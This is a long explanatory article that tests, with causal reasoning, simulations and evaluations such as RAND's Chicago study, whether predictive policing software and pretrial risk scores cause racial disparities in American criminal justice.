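# Do predictive policing and risk assessment tools cause racial disparities in criminal justice? The causal tests and what they show

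## The question, the tools and the causal test

Predictive policing uses statistical software to forecast where crime will occur, or who will commit or suffer it, so that police can act beforehand. Risk assessment uses a scoring system to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again, and a judge or parole board sees the estimate before deciding. Predictive policing began to grow rapidly in the United States in the late 2000s, when William Bratton, then chief of the Los Angeles Police Department, began working with federal officials on data-driven forecasting, according to a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a think tank in Washington.

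The controversy over both practices centres on race. American police arrest Black people at higher rates than white people, and American judges detain them at higher rates too. The tools are built from the records of those police and judges. A racial disparity is a measured difference in outcomes between racial groups, whatever its cause and whether or not it is unjust. Hardly anyone in the debate doubts that such disparities exist. People disagree about how much of them the tools cause, and how much would remain if police and courts stopped using the tools.

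### Three kinds of tool

Place-based tools forecast where crime will occur. The best known is PredPol, which grew out of a collaboration between the Los Angeles police and the University of California, Los Angeles, around 2010 and became the most widely used predictive policing software in the country. Its designers adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. Just as a quake raises the chance of another nearby soon afterwards, a recorded burglary raises the forecast for the surrounding blocks. PredPol divides a city into boxes of 500 by 500 feet and uses crime reports to flag, each day, the boxes with the highest forecast for a given type of crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) counted about 80 predictions a day in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of some 54,000 people that never had more than 22 reported crimes of any type in a day during the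 ten-month period studied. Los Angeles averaged just over a thousand predictions a day.

Risk terrain modelling, a rival method, uses features of the surroundings, such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant buildings, as well as past crimes. In Newark, New Jersey, it linked many aggravated assaults to vacant lots, and a local housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on first, which did not require police patrols.

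Person-based tools rank individuals. Chicago's police kept a scored list of people at risk of violence from 2012 to 2019. In 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, began flagging residents, including minors, as likely future offenders and repeatedly sending deputies to their homes, often at night. Under a 2024 settlement, the office paid $105,000 to four residents, acknowledged that it had violated their constitutional rights, and permanently ended the programme. What officials do with a list matters at least as much as how a computer compiles it. The R Street Institute contrasts Pasco with focused deterrence, in which police also identify the people at highest risk but combine a warning with an offer of social services. In one systematic review of that approach, most of the two dozen programmes reduced violence.

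Court risk scores rate a defendant or prisoner. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed from about 750,000 cases, is a good example because its workings are public. APPR's *How the PSA Works* sets them out (APPR, short for Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, supports the courts that use the tool). Nine factors, all to do with age, the current charge and the person's record, feed three predictions: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for violence. For missed court dates only four factors count:

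- a pending charge at the time of arrest
- any prior conviction
- a missed court date in the past two years
- a missed court date before that

The tool assigns points to each factor and converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6. Race is not an input, but age counts towards the prediction of a new arrest, and Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger.

A risk score estimates only how likely an event is. The recommendations to judges come from a "release conditions matrix", a grid each locality writes to convert scores into suggested conditions of release. The distinction between score and recommendation matters because a court can change either one without changing the other.

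*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of the research on courts, concludes that most instruments now in use around the world appear to rest on classical statistics, not machine learning, which would make them simpler than public arguments about "algorithms" in court tend to suggest. The PSA's weights seem to come from logistic regression, which estimates how much each factor raises the odds of an event, with the results rounded to whole numbers for easy scoring. COMPAS, a commercial score from Equivant (formerly Northpointe), is less well documented, but attempts to reconstruct it suggest something close to a weighted sum. The only working machine-learning system that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify belongs to Pennsylvania's parole board.

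Such scores predict moderately well. In a review of six pretrial instruments, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the area under the curve, the usual measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen person who later missed court or was rearrested had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

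### What police and courts use in late 2026

PredPol renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Its customers moved to SoundThinking, which makes the gunshot detector ShotSpotter. SoundThinking hired Geolitica's engineers but told The Markup that it had not bought any crime-prediction code. It sells its own patrol tool, which SoundThinking's *ResourceRouter* describes as forecasting serious crimes such as robbery, burglary and car theft and turning the forecasts into patrol assignments for each shift. Police in South Bend, Indiana, use the tool. So do police in Rocky Mount, North Carolina, and Worcester, Massachusetts, according to *Rocky Mount Police Department* and *Worcester Police Department* in Atlas of Surveillance, a public catalogue of police technology. SoundThinking has announced that adoption more than doubled.

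The British government is expanding police AI. In January 2026 the Home Office announced £115 million for PoliceAI, a programme for all 43 forces in England and Wales, though the money covers much more than forecasting, including administrative software. The Metropolitan Police and Avon and Somerset Police now use "crime-predicting" technology, according to campaigners who held public meetings in autumn 2026 (Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall* and *Safety Not Surveillance Bristol Townhall*).

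Person-based lists have fared worse. Chicago and Pasco County have abandoned theirs, and Los Angeles shut its own down in 2019. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that forecast an individual's criminal behaviour by profiling. The idea persists, though. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a finding by the news site 404 Media that units of the US Border Patrol analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who then pull over drivers not suspected of a specific crime.

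Court scores are the most firmly established of the three. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the PSA statewide, as have many counties elsewhere, and officials run hundreds of thousands of assessments a year. The Montana Judicial Branch names the PSA as that state's validated pretrial tool. California's pilot counties have used four different instruments, including the PSA, according to California Courts' *Pretrial Release*. The best national count is from autumn 2021, when Mapping Pretrial Injustice, a project that tracks these tools, found that only four states (Arkansas, Massachusetts, Mississippi and Wyoming) had no courts using one before trial.

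### The two claims

The charge that these tools cause racial harm reached a wide public in May 2016, when ProPublica's investigation *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) described software used across the United States to predict future criminals as "biased against blacks". *End Pre-Crime*, from the British campaign group Open Rights Group, argues that predictive policing relies on flawed police data, which makes communities that police already watch too closely look riskier than they are, "leading to more racist policing". Dillon Reisman of the American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey told The Markup that the tools only "worsen the inequalities of policing".

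The charge against predictive policing rests on a possible feedback loop. Predictions send officers to a neighbourhood, the officers record more crime there because they are present to see it, and the new records raise the next round of predictions. If that happens, the software would amplify an old bias, not just copy it. Vendors try to design around this. SoundThinking, for example, says that it leaves out misdemeanours and nuisance offences, which police tend to discover for themselves, and models only crimes that the public usually reports.

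The deflationary claim is that a tool adds little to a racial disparity that other causes produce. Its proponents point to police decisions about where to deploy officers, whom to stop and how to use their powers. These decisions, they argue, produced the arrest records before any software used them, and would keep producing lopsided arrests if a city banned the software. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at American University who wrote a book on big-data policing, summed up the view to The Markup: "The problem with predictive policing is the policing part." Proponents also point further back, to structural causes, meaning the laws, institutions and social conditions, such as segregation and poverty, that shape outcomes whichever tool is in use. On this view, revising an algorithm can do only limited good, because the discrimination enters elsewhere.

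Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly find that algorithmic aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and that judges often depart from the tools' advice. But their finding is about decisions in general, and a small average effect could still fall mostly on one racial group.

Critics and deflationists both accept that police records are shaped by past policing, so evidence that a tool's data are skewed does not decide between them. They disagree about what would happen to the disparity without the tool. Critics expect it would shrink noticeably, while deflationists expect it would stay roughly the same. A tool that adds almost nothing to a disparity can still waste money or, like Pasco County's, lead officials to violate people's rights, so the deflationary claim is not a defence of the software.

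### What makes a tool a cause

A disagreement about what would happen calls for an account of causation that covers hypothetical changes, and the philosopher James Woodward gave one in 2003. On his interventionist account, a factor causes an outcome if changing that factor, and nothing else that independently affects the outcome, would change the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Its reading falls before a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand would not bring rain.

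The test depends on the phrase "and nothing else that matters independently". Woodward and another philosopher, Christopher Hitchcock, spelled it out as four conditions that an intervention must meet, and each corresponds to a common mistake about these tools. Suppose a county's judges start using a risk score in January, and by summer they are detaining fewer Black defendants.

The intervention must fully control whether the tool is used, overriding whatever decided this before. If each judge chooses whether to look at the score, a comparison of judges who look with judges who don't will partly reflect differences in temperament. The intervention must also affect the outcome only through the tool. Counties often introduce a score together with new training or a new bail law, and the law may be the cause of a drop in detention. The intervention must not result from something that affects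 the outcome separately, such as the arrival of a reforming chief judge who would have released more people with or without a score. All other causes of detention, including the mix of charges that police bring in, must stay the same.

When a change meets these conditions, the size of the effect is a subtraction. Write *Y* for the outcome and *B* for the background circumstances, and let "do" mark a value that an intervention has set. The effect of having the tool (*x*) instead of the alternative (*x′*) is then

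*Y*(do *x*, *B*) − *Y*(do *x′*, *B*).

The *B* is easy to overlook, but it matters because the same tool may have an effect in a county where judges follow it and none in a county where they ignore it. An effect measured in one setting may not hold in another.

The interventionist view of causation has two consequences for the dispute over race. First, a tool that merely passes on the bias in its data can still be a cause of disparity. If different software using the same records would have led to a smaller gap, then the choice of software made a difference, even if the bias came from the police. Second, patrol practice, bail law, poverty and the tool can all be causes of one disparity. Interventionists count omissions too, so a legislature's failure to limit cash bail may be another cause. This favours the deflationists, because we learn very little from finding that a tool is one cause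 until we know how large its effect is.

### Four questions that look alike

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from answering one question with evidence that belongs to another.

A tool's scores often differ by race. In 2021 The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo found that PredPol's predictions in 38 American cities fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This finding doesn't show why the predictions followed that pattern or whether anyone acted on them.

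One test of a tool is whether its errors differ by race. Measuring errors requires a threshold, the score at which a person or place is put in a higher risk category. A false positive is someone above the threshold for whom the predicted event is not later recorded, and a false negative is someone below it for whom it is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that lowering the threshold produces more false positives, raising it produces more false negatives, and statistics cannot determine where it should be set. When the predicted event is recorded more often in one group than in another, the groups have different base rates, and a single threshold will usually give them different error rates too. The measure of error is also doubtful, because a prediction of rearrest counts as correct only if police make an arrest.

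Does using the tool change outcomes? Plainfield shows that the answer can differ greatly from the answers to the other two questions. Of the 38 cities, only Plainfield supplied more than a day's worth of data on where its officers had been. They had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations. Officials attributed those visits to coincidence in a small city, and none of the five arrests made at predicted locations could have come from an officer responding to a prediction. So even if the predictions were racially skewed, they can hardly have altered who went to jail there. A retired sergeant gave a conflicting account on the company's website, praising the software and describing training more than 100 officers to patrol the predicted locations, but the department's captain did not recognise the story. Plainfield is also a single suburban force that disliked the product, so it is poor evidence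 about cities where commanders sent cars to predicted locations every day.

The same investigation also made headlines for finding that fewer than 100 of the 23,631 predictions it tested matched a later crime report, a success rate below half a percent. That is damning for a product that a police force paid $20,500 to use for a year, but it is little evidence of whether the product affects racial disparities. Whether or not a tool is accurate, it can shift arrests from one neighbourhood to another only if police follow it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make a similar distinction for courts, separating how well a tool predicts, how it compares with an unaided judge, and how its advice affects a judge's decisions. Only the last involves comparing judges' decisions with and without the tool.

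Whether the deflationary claim is right depends on how much of the disparity that change explains, which must be quantified.

### The tool's share

The comparison condition is whatever happens where the tool is absent or different. The tool's share of the disparity is the disparity with the tool minus the disparity in the comparison condition, all divided by the disparity with the tool.

In a hypothetical county, judges who use a risk score detain 40% of Black defendants and 25% of white defendants before trial, a gap of 15 percentage points. Without the score, the same judges would detain 39% and 25%, a gap of 14 points. The tool therefore accounts for 1 of the 15 points, or a little under 7% of the gap. It is a cause of the disparity, and the deflationary claim is true of it.

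The same county's score can be compared with different alternatives. One is a bail schedule, which sets a fixed amount for each charge, and people who cannot pay stay in jail. Another is the same score with a higher threshold for recommending detention.

| Comparison condition | Black defendants detained | White defendants detained | Gap in points | Tool's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same judges, no score | 39% | 25% | 14 | 1/15, about 7% |
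| Fixed bail schedule | 45% | 27% | 18 | −3/15, or −20% |
| Same score, higher threshold | 34% | 22% | 12 | 3/15, or 20% |

The tool is the same in every row, and only the alternative it is compared with changes. Compared with the bail schedule, the tool narrows the gap, so its share is negative. Compared with a more lenient version of itself, it accounts for a fifth of the gap. A vendor could cite the second row and a critic the third, and both would have the arithmetic right. Any claim about what a tool adds is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternative, and the sensible alternative is whatever officials would do without the tool.

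The tool's share of the disparity can be zero even when the tool sends more people to jail. If judges would have detained 35% and 20% of the two groups without the score, and detain 40% and 25% with it, the gap is 15 points either way and the share is zero, although the tool has put an extra 5% of each group in jail. Measured as a ratio, the disparity falls with the tool, from 1.75 to 1.6. A small share can also represent many people, since one percentage point is 100 people in a court system that handles 10,000 Black defendants a year. One also cannot subtract the tool's share from 100% and divide the rest among other causes, because the shares of causes that interact need not add up to 100%.

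### How researchers find the comparison

Researchers cannot observe the same county in the same month both with and without a tool, so they have to find a substitute for the case they can't observe. Most use one of three designs.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign the tool by lottery to some cases, shifts or districts and not to others. The two groups differ only by chance, so if they are large enough, a later difference in outcomes must come from the tool.

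In a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control, such as a new state law or a software update, changes the tool for some people or places but not for others. Comparing the two groups is valid only if nothing else that affects the outcome changed for the first group at the same time. Researchers can argue that this condition is met but can rarely prove it.

Regression discontinuity compares people who scored just below the cut-off for a high-risk label with people who scored just above it. The two groups should be nearly alike except for the label, so a jump in detention at the cut-off measures the label's effect on people near it. It does not measure the effect on people with much higher or lower scores.

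## Simulated patrols in Oakland and Baltimore: can predictions reinforce themselves?

The feedback loop is the critics' strongest argument, because it could turn a small bias in the original records into a large one, until most patrols go to one neighbourhood. This can happen only if officers follow the predictions and record crimes they would otherwise have missed. Officers in Plainfield hardly ever followed the predictions.

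PredPol's formula shows where new records enter. For each box on the map, the forecast rate of crime at time *t* is

λ(*t*) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*))

Here μ is the box's background rate, and the sum runs over past crimes, at times *tᵢ*. Each past crime raises the forecast by an amount that fades at a speed set by ω, and θ is the number of follow-on crimes expected from each. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) relays an objection to borrowing this formula from earthquake science, which is that seismographs are everywhere and register an earthquake wherever it happens, while police officers are not everywhere. The times *tᵢ* include only recorded crimes, and a patrol can add to that record.

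### Oakland's drug records

The best-known demonstration is a simulation of drug policing in Oakland, California, by Lum and Isaac in *To predict and serve?* (2016). They chose drugs because a national health survey estimates drug use without relying on police data. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas, around West Oakland and International Boulevard, as elsewhere in the city.

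Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in every group.

Lum and Isaac calculated that twofold gap from the historical records alone, before any simulated patrol had added to them, so it does not include feedback. To study feedback, they ran a second simulation that raised recorded crime by 20% in every flagged square and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. The forecasts for flagged squares rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. This shows that predictions can reinforce themselves in principle, but Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase rather than measuring it.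 They also compared flagged squares with unflagged ones, not racial groups with each other, so the simulation does not show how much feedback would add to the twofold gap.

The simulation had no comparison condition either. Lum and Isaac acknowledged that human analysts had often worked from the same records, with discriminatory results. Lum went further in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, written for the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), and said that any reasonable machine-learning model would have produced very similar predictions from this data. If an analyst with a map would also have made very similar predictions, PredPol added almost nothing to the twofold gap, and the deflationists are right about that part of the Oakland result.

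PredPol raised a different objection, telling the news site Mic in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* that it leaves drug crimes out of its forecasts because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. Lum answered that the Oakland data included crime reports as well as arrests, and that any police records will reflect uneven policing or reporting. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) also cited emails in which a PredPol lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences the company could predict for San Francisco's police. Oakland never tested the question in practice. According to The Appeal's *Setting the record straight on predictive policing and race*, the city budgeted $158,400 for PredPol, but the police cancelled the contract after an internal committee found no credible evidence that the software reduced crime.

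### An urn and two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the problem to a model that can be solved exactly. The model has one police officer and two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every crime on record in A and a black ball for every crime on record in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. Another ball of the same colour goes into the urn only if the officer finds a crime there.

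Suppose that the districts have the same amount of crime and that every patrol, in either district, has a 50% chance of finding some. Past policing has left six records in A and only four in B. The first five days might go like this:

| Day | District patrolled | Crime found? | Records in A | Records in B | Chance that the next patrol goes to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 6 | 4 | 60% |
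| 1 | A | Yes | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| 2 | A | No | 7 | 4 | 64% |
| 3 | A | Yes | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| 4 | B | Yes | 8 | 5 | 62% |
| 5 | A | Yes | 9 | 5 | 64% |

A's lead grows a little in this run, but averaged over many runs it does not. At the start, the next recorded crime has a 60% chance of coming from A, which would raise A's share to 7/11, and a 40% chance of coming from B, which would lower it to 6/11. A's average share is then 0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6, the same as its starting share. On average, feedback preserves the bias in the starting records but does not increase it.

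In the long run, A's share settles at a value drawn from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting counts. If A starts with six records and B with four, A's share averages 60% with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, and B ends up with more patrols in roughly a quarter of runs. If they start with 60 and 40, the standard deviation is only about 5 points, so A's share usually stays close to 60% and the old bias persists. An officer who instead chose between the districts by coin toss each morning would gradually learn that they are alike.

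The result is different if patrols find crime at different rates. Ensign and colleagues give the example of one region with a crime rate of 10% and another with 11%. Whatever the starting records, the second region eventually gets all the patrols. This outcome depends on how often officers record a crime per visit, so it would also occur in two districts with equal crime if officers enforced the law a little more strictly in one of them. This is the critics' strongest argument, because slightly stricter enforcement in a Black neighbourhood could lead to every patrol going there.

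That can take a very long time. At rates of 10% and 11%, the busier region's records must grow about 2,000-fold for the ratio of patrols between the two regions to double. The ratio changes faster when the rates differ more, or when the model discards old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues applied the urn model to the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded crime, using estimated daily drug incidents of 3.69 and 2.82 and giving each record a 1% chance of expiring every day. Policing in proportion to crime would send 56.7% of patrols to the busier area, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn model moved towards sending all of them there.

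Reports from residents restrain the feedback loop because they come from both districts, wherever the officer is. When reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, the model's formula sends about 60% of patrols to the busier area. That is three percentage points too many, but far from a runaway loop. This result depends on the generous assumption that residents everywhere report crime in proportion to how much of it there is.

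Ensign and colleagues also found a way to stop the feedback. If officers spend 90% of their days in A, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in B. With this change, the urn settled at the correct shares. This was the only change to the model, so the feedback must have caused the error.

### Baltimore with and without PredPol

Neither of these studies compared PredPol with the method it usually replaces, hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places where crime has recently been concentrated. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, February 2026) made that comparison for Baltimore. It represented hot-spot policing with kernel density estimation, a technique that smooths individual crimes into a heat map. One version used the past month of records and another the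 past year.

Each method distributed 40 or 400 simulated police officers among the city's neighbourhoods every day for 300 days, starting on 1 January 2019. The crimes came from the city's database and included either all types or only aggravated assaults. With *k* officers in a neighbourhood, the chance of detecting any crime there was 1 − 0.5^*k*, or 50% with one officer, 75% with two and 87.5% with three. In half the simulations, residents also reported 40% of crimes. The simulation added detected and reported crimes to the records used for the next day's forecast. The two options each for officer numbers, crime types and resident reporting made eight settings, and Semsar and colleagues ran each one 20 times.

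They measured the racial gap as the difference in average police share between Black and white neighbourhoods, and also as the difference in police share relative to crime share. They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly police were spread across individual neighbourhoods. It is 0 when every neighbourhood gets the same share and approaches 1 when a single neighbourhood gets everything. They measured accuracy as the proportion of crimes that officers detected.

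Averaged over the 300 days, PredPol had the smallest racial gap in police share in five of the eight settings, the smallest gap relative to crime in six, and the highest accuracy in seven. The year-long heat map had the widest gap in police share in six settings. Compared with using that map, PredPol therefore reduced the disparity in at least those six.

The trends were less favourable. The table shows in how many of the eight settings each kind of inequality grew during the simulation.

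| Inequality that grew | PredPol | Heat map, past month | Heat map, past year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between individual neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Inequality also grew faster under PredPol on most measures, though in most settings the racial gap in police share changed fastest under the month-long heat map. By the last day, the year-long map had become the most accurate method in six of the eight settings, so PredPol might lose its accuracy advantage in a longer run. Semsar and colleagues did not extend the simulation because real crime patterns shift over longer periods, which would make the effect of feedback harder to see.

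The direction in which patrols drifted depended on which crime records PredPol used. With only aggravated assaults, patrols moved towards Black neighbourhoods over time. Using all crimes moved them towards white neighbourhoods in most settings, and mostly white areas such as Mount Vernon and Canton were among those that most often got more police than their share of crime would justify. Black neighbourhoods still received more police on average in most of the simulations. The drift also complicates the fairness results, because the racial gap is measured as an absolute difference. It shrinks as patrols move from Black neighbourhoods to white ones, but grows again if they keep moving after the gap reaches zero.

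The design's weakest part is treating the police database as a complete list of crimes. If Baltimore's officers had recorded too much crime in Black neighbourhoods, a patrol map that matched those records would count as fair.

### Arrests and victims' reports

PredPol and its critics disagree in large part about which records go into the feedback loop. In *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2018), Jeffrey Brantingham, an anthropologist who co-founded the company, distinguishes four ways police learn of a crime: someone calls them, they notice a sign such as a broken window, they catch the offender in the act, or they find evidence during an unrelated stop. Police learn of most property crimes through calls, and a burglary victim can call from a street that no patrol has visited for weeks. Officers discover most drug offences themselves, and an arrest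 for possession usually requires an officer to be there.

Crime reports depend partly on policing. Isaac cites research on 26 large American cities in which 10% more officers per head was associated with a 1.54% rise in the rate at which victims reported household larceny. In the urn model, 10% more patrols in a district would mean 10% more discoveries there. This suggests that the feedback loop is much weaker for reports, though the comparison is rough because one figure describes whole cities and the other a toy model. Harsh policing can also reduce reporting. According to another study Isaac cites, residents of Milwaukee's minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected after police officers there beat Frank Jude. Fewer calls would lower the forecast for those neighbourhoods.

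Differences in how often victims report crime can also skew predictions without a feedback loop. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, simulated crime in Bogotá using a survey of how often residents of each district were victims and how often they told the police. In Usaquén, 18% of residents had been victims in half a year, the highest rate in the city, but only 13% of victims had reported the crime. A PredPol-style model trained on reports predicted only 20.4% as many hot spots there as the true pattern of crime warranted. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported the crime, it predicted 126.1% as many as warranted. The simulated patrols did not affect the crime records, so the distortion came entirely from differences in reporting.

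This distortion can work against Black neighbourhoods or in their favour. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, assaults by Black offenders on Black victims had the highest reporting rate of any racial pairing, 44% compared with 25–33% for the others. High reporting draws patrols in, which could mean quicker help for victims or more stops of people who have done nothing. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, a report on a field trial in Los Angeles, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) accept that a loop may be possible with reported crime, but argue that it would pull police towards places where residents are calling for them.

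Simulations can show that a loop is possible and what conditions it needs, but they cannot measure its size in a real city, because researchers choose the numbers that determine it, such as the 20% in the Oakland model or the 50% chance of detection in the Baltimore model. The Oakland, urn and Baltimore models also leave out deterrence. Their patrols find crime but never prevent it, whereas a real patrol that scares off burglars leaves fewer burglaries to record. A field experiment in Pittsburgh, *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), suggests how far reality can depart from such assumptions. Officers there made about 20,000 patrols of predicted hot spots and only four arrests, according to Akpinar and colleagues.

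## Chicago's list of people at risk of violence

A list of names can reinforce itself in the same way as a map of hot spots. The Los Angeles police had a list that did this, as part of a programme called Operation LASER. A violent crime on a resident's record, gang affiliation, an arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation each added five points to the resident's score. This produced too many names to be useful, so the police added a point for every contact with an officer. They then told officers to seek out and stop the people with the most points, and each stop added another point. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who did fieldwork with the Los Angeles police, describes the scheme in *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the National Academies' record of a workshop.

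Chicago's equivalent, the Strategic Subject List, left better evidence, including released data, an official review and an evaluation with a comparison group. *Predictive policing and algorithmic fairness* (2023), by Hung and Yen, two philosophers in Taiwan, uses the list as its main example in a detailed causal argument for the deflationary claim.

### How the police scored people

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built six versions of the model for Chicago's police between 2012 and 2019. The first drew on research showing that homicide victims had often been arrested alongside other future victims. It had only two inputs, both counts of people who later became homicide victims. The first count covered people arrested with the subject, and the second covered people arrested with any of those people. Recent arrests counted for more, and each extra link to a victim raised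 the predicted risk by more than the last.

By the fifth version, the police were scoring everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, on a scale up to 500. Posadas (2017), in *How strategic is Chicago's Strategic Subjects List?*, an analysis for the research group Upturn, lists the eight inputs:

- age at the latest arrest
- times shot
- times a victim of aggravated battery or assault
- arrests for violence
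- arrests for drugs
- arrests for unlawful use of a weapon
- the trend in recent criminal activity
- gang affiliation

The sixth version, the Crime and Victimization Risk Model, replaced the list in January 2019. It no longer used drug arrests or gang affiliation, and it put people into risk tiers. Both later versions predicted whether a person would be involved in a shooting over the next 18 months, without distinguishing shooters from victims. Race was not an input.

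Posadas estimated that age alone accounted for about 89% of the variation in the fifth version's scores. The Chicago Police Department later told residents that its programme judged people by their specific recent involvement in crime, "not generic factors relating to personal attributes". But the sixth version still used age and still placed younger people in higher tiers.

The scores also did little to reduce the number of people for police to focus on. The police said they took an interest in people who scored 250 or more, and 287,404 of the 398,684 people in the released data scored above 250. That is about 24 people for each of Chicago's roughly 12,000 officers.

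Journalists found that 56% of the city's Black men in their twenties had a score, and that Black men made up 85% of the people with the highest score. The first figure mostly reflects arrests, because people were scored if they had been arrested. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) confirms that the racial make-up of scored people matched that of people arrested. The second figure is far above the Black male share of the population, about 15%, but the model predicted shootings, and Hung and Yen point out that Black men were about 72% of Chicago's homicide victims in 2017. That comparison is also rough, since it covers victims of all ages and leaves out shooters and people who survived.

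Police used the scores to help choose people for "custom notifications", home visits that combined a warning with an offer of social services. Anyone who had received a visit might face harsher charges at their next arrest, even if no earlier arrest had led to a conviction. District commanders could also use the scores to select repeat offenders for tougher prosecution, and from March 2015 officers mentioned the scores in arrest reports.

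Many officers misunderstood the scores. One district commander told the Inspector General that about 95% of scored people were gang members or associates, but the police's own data identified only 16.3% as gang members. According to the workshop record, John Hollywood, a researcher at the think tank RAND, which evaluated the programme, said many people saw the list as one of "bad guys". He said it was mainly a list of potential victims, because Chicago's police solved so few shootings.

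### What happened to the first 426 people

Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated the first version of the list for RAND. On 26 March 2013 the police sent commanders the names of 426 people, and the researchers followed them for a year. The department had refused to choose the names by lottery, but its selection method was a partial substitute because it left off many people with high scores. Each of the 22 districts was supposed to get its own 20 highest scorers, so a score high enough for the list in a quiet district might not be enough in a violent one. Police analysts also added and removed names at their discretion.

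Saunders and colleagues drew their comparison group from 17,754 unlisted people with at least one arrest link to a homicide victim. They gave more weight to those who most resembled the listed people in risk score, age, race and arrest history. The weighted group carried about as much statistical information as 273 people. Its risk scores were still somewhat lower than the listed people's, so the researchers also adjusted for that difference.

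| Outcome within a year | Estimated ratio, listed to similar unlisted people | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Being shot | 0.80 | No |
| Being killed | 1.04 | No |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | No |
| A recorded street contact with police | 1.48 | Yes |

The list did not protect the people on it, and it included only three of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year. It led to more contact with police and apparently to more arrests for shootings. The increase in shooting arrests is based on very small numbers, nine listed people against five in the matched group. Taken at face value, a ratio of 2.88 means that roughly six of the nine arrests would not have happened without the list. The police explained the increase by saying that they looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues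 found this more plausible than the possibility that the list had led to more shootings, though they could not rule that out.

The comparison may not isolate the effect of the list. Analysts chose some names using their own information, and if they favoured people they already suspected of violence, those people would have been arrested more often even without the list. Matching people on recorded characteristics would not remove this difference if the records didn't capture it.

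Saunders and colleagues did not estimate effects separately by race, so their results do not show how much the tool contributed to any disparity. Black people made up 77% of the list and 77.5% of the 17,754 people in the pool it was drawn from, so the selection barely changed the Black share. If the list affected everyone equally, four or five of the six extra arrests would have been of Black people, which is too few to change a citywide racial gap much.

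The later versions covered hundreds of thousands of people, and the Inspector General found that neither the police nor RAND had evaluated versions two to five. Press reports are a poor substitute for an evaluation. According to one, police arrested 280 people with scores in four gang raids in 2016. Hung and Yen reply that police arrested these people for other reasons, such as gang involvement. In any case, the number is weak evidence that the scores led to the arrests, because nearly anyone with a recent arrest had a score.

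### Hung and Yen's argument

Hung and Yen's graph has five parts: arrest records, the model's input, the model's output, police action and reported crime. Police action includes where commanders send officers and how officers use their powers. An arrow means one part affects another.

| Arrow | Hung and Yen's reason |
|---|---|
| Police action → arrest records | Officers record minor offences that they are present to see |
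| Arrest records → reported crime | Where arrests are common, young people have less chance of a good job or education, and so fewer alternatives to crime |
| Reported crime → police action | High crime figures bring more officers |
| Police action → reported crime | Heavy policing leaves less money for services that prevent crime, or simply detects more of it |
| Arrest records → model input | The model learns from arrests |
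| Model input → model output | The input determines the scores |
| Police action → model input and output | Biased policing taints the data and the predictions |
| Model output → police action | High predictions bring more officers |

The first three arrows form a cycle. Police action produces arrests, arrests raise crime figures, and crime figures bring more police. Hung and Yen illustrate this with Chicago's 11th District, which is mainly Black and poorer than most. In 2017 it had more shootings and homicides than any other district, and its officers responded to the most calls. The cycle doesn't require software, so banning the model would remove its input and output from the graph but leave the cycle in place.

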